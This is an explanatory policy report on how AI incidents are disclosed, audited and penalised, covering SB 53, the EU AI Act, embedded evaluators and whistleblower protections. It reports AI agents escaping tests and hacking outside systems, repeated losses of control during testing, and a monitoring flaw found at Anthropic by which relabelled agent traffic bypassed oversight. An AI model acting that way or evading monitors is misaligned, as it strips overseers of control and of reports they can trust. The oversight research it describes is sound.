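Companies listed on American stock markets have had a separate reason to disclose incidents, because securities law requires them to tell investors about anything material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how many AI incidents reach investors through these disclosures.

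The study started with the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. It could match 307 of them to 21 listed American companies, mostly to Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. It then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special filings for the 12 months after each incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
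|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general passages covered both the technology and the harm involved. The researchers also read all the filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures. A sample that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%, which would add about 22 disclosures and still leave more than nine in ten incidents undisclosed.

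Most of the companies probably broke no rule. The incidents that companies did disclose in their filings mainly had large financial effects or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported $304 million, and GM reported $478 million for Cruise. Materiality depends on the size of the company, so a loss of $50 million hardly matters to Alphabet's investors but could ruin a startup. The study found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than minor ones, but with only seven disclosures it could have detected only a very large difference.

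The 307 incidents had all been in the news, so investors could have read about them elsewhere, and the database left out failures that companies kept to themselves. The study also excluded private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic, so it provides little evidence of what those two developers would disclose. It does show that a general duty to report what matters to investors produces almost no record of AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?*, which compared incidents with companies' risk disclosures, also supports this conclusion.

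### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

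The Dulles case is a standard argument for reporting near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a regulator can learn from them without waiting for a fatal one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

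NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives around 100,000 reports a year and removes names and other identifying details from them. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, though the FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. There is no protection for accidents, crimes, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA warns that the number of reports on a topic can't show how common the problem is.

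*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to see what AI could borrow from them. Aviation's system is hard to copy partly because there are only a few large AI developers. Removing a name protects a pilot, who is one of hundreds of thousands, but an anonymous account of agents escaping from a test and hacking a well-known startup would point to one of those developers. The state laws also put the duty to report on the company, while the people who know most about such events are its employees. A confidential channel for individual engineers would be closer to the aviation model than another form for the company's lawyers.

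### GovAI's seven recommendations and the objections to them

The GovAI brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends seven changes to the state and European rules.

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The difficulty is volume. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in a thousand bumps against a permission it lacks, a loose definition would produce 1,000 reports daily, probably far more than New York's newly staffed oversight office could read. The federal practices use a narrower definition, under which a near miss must have created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Even so, companies would decide what was foreseeable.
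2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face and Gemini hacks both happened during tests. But testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and if they had to report every success, companies might test less. A rule could avoid this by covering only tests whose effects reach a real system outside.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators would need access to trade secrets and to models that few outsiders understand, and there aren't many people qualified to do the work.
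4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that a victim can find out whose agent broke in. An identifying tag helps only if the agent keeps it, which an agent that is already evading its controls might not do. Tags could also reveal which customers use an agent and what for.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Evidence about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and soon overwritten, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's account of the European rules. However, complete logs contain customers' conversations, which developers may have promised to delete.
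6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. The obvious danger is that careless companies will use them to escape responsibility.
7. Require developers to plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry. A description of a flaw can help attackers before other companies have fixed it, and may give competitors useful technical details. Officials also need enough expertise to judge whether a fix works.

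The changes to what counts as reportable seem the easiest to defend, because without them the other five would apply to very few events. A company doesn't have to investigate, explain or fix an incident that the law doesn't cover. These changes also need better monitoring. If a developer must report each near miss it notices but has no duty to look for them, it can cut its workload by looking less.

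### What a safe harbour should protect

A candid report may state what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists and competitors can't use those laws to get them, but the exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the same facts. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal notes that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

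*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay on joining and get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. This would give them a reason to stay in the scheme, but someone would still have to notice when a member withheld information.

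The main objection to protecting companies from liability is that it harms victims. Australia's government might reasonably ask why OpenAI should escape a claim over the Medicare portal just because it had filed a report. The aviation scheme largely avoids this problem because it waives only the regulator's own penalty. The same rule for AI would spare a company a fine if it reported an unintended event within the deadline, but wouldn't affect anyone's right to sue.

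On those terms, Anthropic would probably have had protection for the visa applications, which did little harm and which it reported itself. OpenAI would have lost protection for the Medicare incident because it waited a month to report it. A company that reports on time but leaves out the worst fact, as Cruise did, should also lose protection. Otherwise, a company could get protection by disclosing only what officials would have found out anyway.

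This narrower protection may not be enough to make companies candid. As in the earlier example of rewarded self-reporting, removing the fine gives a company little reason to come forward if it expects lawsuits and bad publicity to cost more than the fine would have.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. In a LinkedIn post, it said that a duty to report wasn't enough and that companies should also have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for signs of serious trouble, such as hacking or reading confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

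These proposals address developers' failure to notice incidents. A developer that had to monitor its test agents for break-ins would find it harder to explain overlooking one for months. But a monitoring duty wouldn't change the definition of a critical safety incident, so a company could comply fully, detect a breach like the one at Hugging Face on the day it happened and still not have to report it to California.

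Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes one expert who suspects that the request would also protect OpenAI's lead by making development more expensive for its competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research at great cost. If monitoring cost every developer $60 million a year, a company with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on monitoring, and one with $15 billion would spend 0.4%.

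The objection is fair, but the burden depends on how lawmakers write the rule. They could tie the required monitoring to how many agents a company runs and what those agents can access, so a small developer with a few isolated tests would pay much less. OpenAI's motives also don't affect whether the monitoring would work.

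## Independent checks on AI developers' figures

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may cover different kinds of event, so they don't show what share of its cases OpenAI published. But OpenAI's own reports had not included the larger count, which became public through a state investigation.

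Several groups could check a developer's figures, and they differ mainly in who controls their access.

| Who checks | What they can usually see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators and auditors | The model through an interface, sometimes internal documents | The developer, by contract |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | The developer, by contract |
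| Government testing institutes | Models shortly before release | Mostly the developer, by agreement |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Documents and answers that the law lets them demand | The law and, in a dispute, the courts |
| Employees | Whatever their job shows them | The developer, although the law may protect those who speak out |

Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But the developer can refuse access to anyone in the first three rows of the table. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer, and they often had only days to test it.

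### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, proposed a system of frontier AI audits. Independent auditors would verify what a developer says about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would have access to information that the public doesn't. (Some of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably get more work under such a system.)

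The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The Californian and New York laws do not cover social harms.

The auditors would examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead. A developer's public chatbot may pass every test while staff use a riskier version in-house. A model may become more dangerous after the audit because the company lets it use a new tool. Or the company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly.

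Auditors would also check what chips the company has and how it uses them. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips and can account for 85% of their time over a year. At 35% utilisation, the other 15% would be enough for a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold in the state laws. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but an auditor could ask the developer about the unexplained time.

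Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, with costs that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, with and without safety filters; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
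| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the sample |
| 3. High | Several years | Everything, including model weights and training data, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

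The researchers recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, and could therefore find out whether it had published only the flattering results. But neither level would reveal a training run that the company had left out of its records. Detecting one requires level 3, which wasn't feasible in January 2026. The researchers thought it might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon.

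Two of their other rules resemble fixes made in carbon markets. Under the first, an auditor should assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, much as a regulator applies a high default value to a plant that hasn't measured its emissions. Under the second, an audit's conclusions should lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, because an AI system can change within days.

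### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that evaluators work in the developer's offices with the same access as its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers (staff who study whether models do what people intend). The developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to give to the evaluators. The paper, published in September 2026, recommends that they begin with three areas:

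- whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its internal agents, and what staff do with the alarms
- which systems those agents can reach, and whether they can get round the restrictions
- whether models develop bad tendencies during training that a test of the finished model would miss

The evaluators would stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether a deletion affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish the recommendations it accepted, with a plan for carrying them out. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the system matured, to a government body.

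This would help most with incidents, since the evaluators could compare a company's reports with its logs. It would help less with compute, because none of the three starting areas includes a check of the training compute count, although evaluators could add one.

### What evaluators have done so far

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring. METR said the flaw would have been hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outside test of the model would probably have missed it.

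In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits when they had questions. But they couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The terms also let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

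In both cases the developer invited the evaluators and agreed the terms with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised to host a permanent team, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised similar access. These promises go well beyond the two early visits, but no law requires them, so the companies can withdraw them.

Charities and AI companies pay for most independent checks, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still soften its report so that the developer will give it access to the next model.

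### Where "trust but verify" lacks verification

California designed SB 53 to deal with what Ziosi's report calls an evidence dilemma. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The law therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices if they disclose evidence that officials can verify. An earlier state-commissioned report called this approach "trust but verify".

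California's rules now rely on developers' own reports but mostly lack ways to verify them. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but sets up no routine check that would discover one. Ziosi's report recommends that California develop a stronger evaluation system, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

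Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, as Charnock and colleagues note. It is the first American state law of its kind to do so. One weakness is that the developer hires the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reform. Another is that a compliance audit mainly shows whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework say. If the framework sets a danger threshold that hardly any model could reach, an honest auditor will confirm that the model is below it.

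The EU's code of practice also tells developers to use independent evaluators, provided they can find qualified ones. Meta was among the companies that hadn't signed the voluntary code by January 2026.

### Regulators who can demand an answer

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents and, if these are not enough, test the model through an interface or with access to the source code, or appoint outside experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information has risked a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the underlying rules.

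The Commission has already questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about how they test and contain their models. It plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission may lack power over the models that caused these incidents.

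American officials have relied on older laws. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after a group of states had written to the company about the Hugging Face breach. California opened a formal investigation that month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

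California was not satisfied with the answers, and Bonta filed suit on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Using these laws avoids the question of whether the breach met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The complaint says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

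OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided who is right. If the case goes ahead, the state should learn more than it did from the subpoena, because each side in a civil suit can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath.

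The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to file special reports even when it isn't accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It could use a similar order to ask every large developer the same questions about incidents, which would produce more comparable answers than subpoenas sent to one company at a time.

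### Penalties and revenues

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The $17 billion works out to about $185 million a day. The table shows how long the company would have taken to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalties.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
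|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law, per violation | $2,500 | About 1 second |
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of a year's turnover at the 2025 rate | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, 3% of a year's turnover at the 2026 rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

The EU has two rows because the Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. For a company that has grown twelvefold in a year, this makes the maximum fine much smaller relative to its current revenue. (Revenue also isn't profit. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.)

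The state fines are too small to deter a large developer that would gain much from hiding something. In the earlier example, a developer that was caught would lose its $2 million saving and pay a $1 million fine, so silence was profitable on average if the chance of being caught was below two in three. With a saving of $20 million, silence would be profitable on average at any chance below 95%.

The penalty in California's suit against OpenAI is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. It would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

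The European Commission's power to restrict sales may matter more than its fines. For a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a two-month ban would cost about 3.3% of annual revenue, more than the largest fine.

### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three federal bills that Transformer described in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would require of developers:

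| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

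Requiring approval before release gives a developer a strong reason to supply good evidence, since it can't sell the model until officials are satisfied. But a company can avoid a release rule by keeping its best model in-house, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Evaluators inside the company could see that model as well as released ones.

The SAFE AI Act would also give evaluators a right to be on site that a company couldn't withdraw. The bill had one Republican backer in early December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

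### A Gujarat audit for eight developers

In Gujarat, auditors' false reports of compliance fell by about 80% after researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. An AI version could work as follows:

1. The law fixes what auditors may see, so that a developer can't offer better access to a friendlier one.
2. The regulator accredits lead auditors and draws one at random for each developer every year, leaving out last year's auditor and any with a conflict of interest.
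3. Developers pay a levy in proportion to their revenue into a fund, which pays auditors a fixed fee.
4. A second team repeats a random fifth of the checks in every audit, using logs and model versions that the developer has had to keep.

Suppose there are eight large developers. Level 2 audits at $1.2 million per developer would cost $9.6 million, and repeat checks would bring the total to about $11.5 million. If the eight had combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy on revenue to cover this would be about 0.006%. A developer with revenue of $600 million would pay about $35,000 a year.

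Finding the staff would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. If each audit took ten people four months, eight audits and the repeat checks would need the equivalent of 32 people working all year, which seems possible. Permanent teams of ten at every developer, plus repeat checks, would need 96 people, about a third of a workforce of 300.

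Random assignment works less well with so few auditors. After the regulator excludes last year's auditor and one with a conflict of interest, only two remain, and the developer has an even chance of guessing which it will get. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but each auditor would know it was likely to audit the same developer again within a few years.

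Repeat checks are less weakened by the small number of audits, provided the second team repeats a sample of the checks in each audit. If it instead repeated a fifth of whole audits, an auditor with two clients would have a 64% chance each year that neither audit was repeated. Suppose each audit has 50 checks, of which the auditor fakes five, and the second team repeats ten of the 50. The second team would then have a 31% chance of missing every faked check in one audit, and about a 10% chance of missing them all across two.

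The Gujarat regulator could threaten to expel a bad auditor because others could take over the work. Expelling one of four AI auditors would remove a quarter of the capacity, so that threat would not be very credible. The fund could instead hold back $300,000 of each fee until the second team had finished. An auditor who faked five checks would expect to lose about $207,000 (69% of $300,000), while skipping a tenth of the work could save at most about $120,000.

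This penalty should apply only to checks with a definite answer, such as whether the chip-hours add up, whether a test ran as the company described, or whether an incident in the logs appears in the company's report. Two competent teams can honestly get different capability scores, so the second team should look for abilities the first team missed, without any penalty for the first.

Eight developers are too few for an experiment like Gujarat's, which covered 473 plants, but a regulator could run a smaller one within each company. It could choose half of the developer's figures at random, announce that auditors would check them, and then have the auditors check the other half too. If the unannounced half contained more errors in the company's favour, the regulator would know that expecting a check had made the announced figures more accurate. This would work only once or twice before developers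 came to expect the second check.

### Secrets, security, cost and expertise

Developers worry that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors. Evaluators would read documents and learn working methods, and developers' staff might accidentally tell them more. Assigning audit firms at random increases this risk because it exposes each developer to more people. If four firms took turns and each sent ten people, 40 outsiders would come to know each developer well.

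Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, supervision, limits on which notes can leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. American law already places a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work at banks they have recently examined. The researchers add that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

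Some developers also fear that outside access will help hackers steal a model. Remote evaluation carries this risk because it can mean sending login details over the internet to an organisation with weaker security, and working on site reduces it. Engineers have also tested sealed computing environments, in which an evaluator can examine a model without copying it and the developer can't see the evaluator's questions. These tests have used only small models that nobody uses commercially.

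Legal exposure is harder to fix. After Capital One hired a consultant to examine a data breach, a court ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence against itself, a risk that a rival can avoid by refusing. Confidentiality agreements can't fully solve this, since courts can override them. Requiring audits of every developer would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

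Cost is a weak objection to auditing large developers, though a stronger one for small developers. Even if a level 3 audit cost several million dollars a year, that would be less than an hour of Anthropic's revenue. The bigger burden is probably the time senior engineers would spend explaining their systems. But OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident delayed its research at great cost, and avoiding one such incident could pay for many years of audits.

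There is more disagreement about who has the expertise to check the figures. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. The British government has built a capable team at its AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but few countries have tried on that scale.

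Private auditors, regulators and developers also hire from the same small pool of people. Since working on Ziosi's report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports. None of this suggests that the report is biased. A regulator that banned everyone with past ties to a developer might have hardly anyone left to hire. Brundage and colleagues would instead forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any they own.

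### Employees who speak out

An employee may know about a training run that the company has never mentioned to an auditor. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

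Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers anyone who reports a suspected violation to the government. That probably protects an engineer who knows that the company has falsified a report. It may not protect one who sees a powerful in-house model running with almost no monitoring, because that can be dangerous without being illegal. Contractors, whom developers often use to test models, are in a weaker position because SB 53's protection refers to employees.

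A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect whistleblowers throughout the United States, whether they are employees or contractors. In the EU, the general law protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential online channel for reports. These EU measures probably offer little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer retaliates there.

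Protection from dismissal also doesn't cover an employee's shares, which can be worth far more than a salary. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements.

A reward could offset some of a whistleblower's risk. American securities law pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, if those penalties exceed $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is unlikely to persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. Rewards would work better if penalties grew with a developer's revenue.

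Charnock and colleagues expect that some employees will tell evaluators working inside a company about concerns they haven't raised with managers, and suggest that the contract explicitly preserve the evaluators' own right to blow the whistle. They also expect some staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see.
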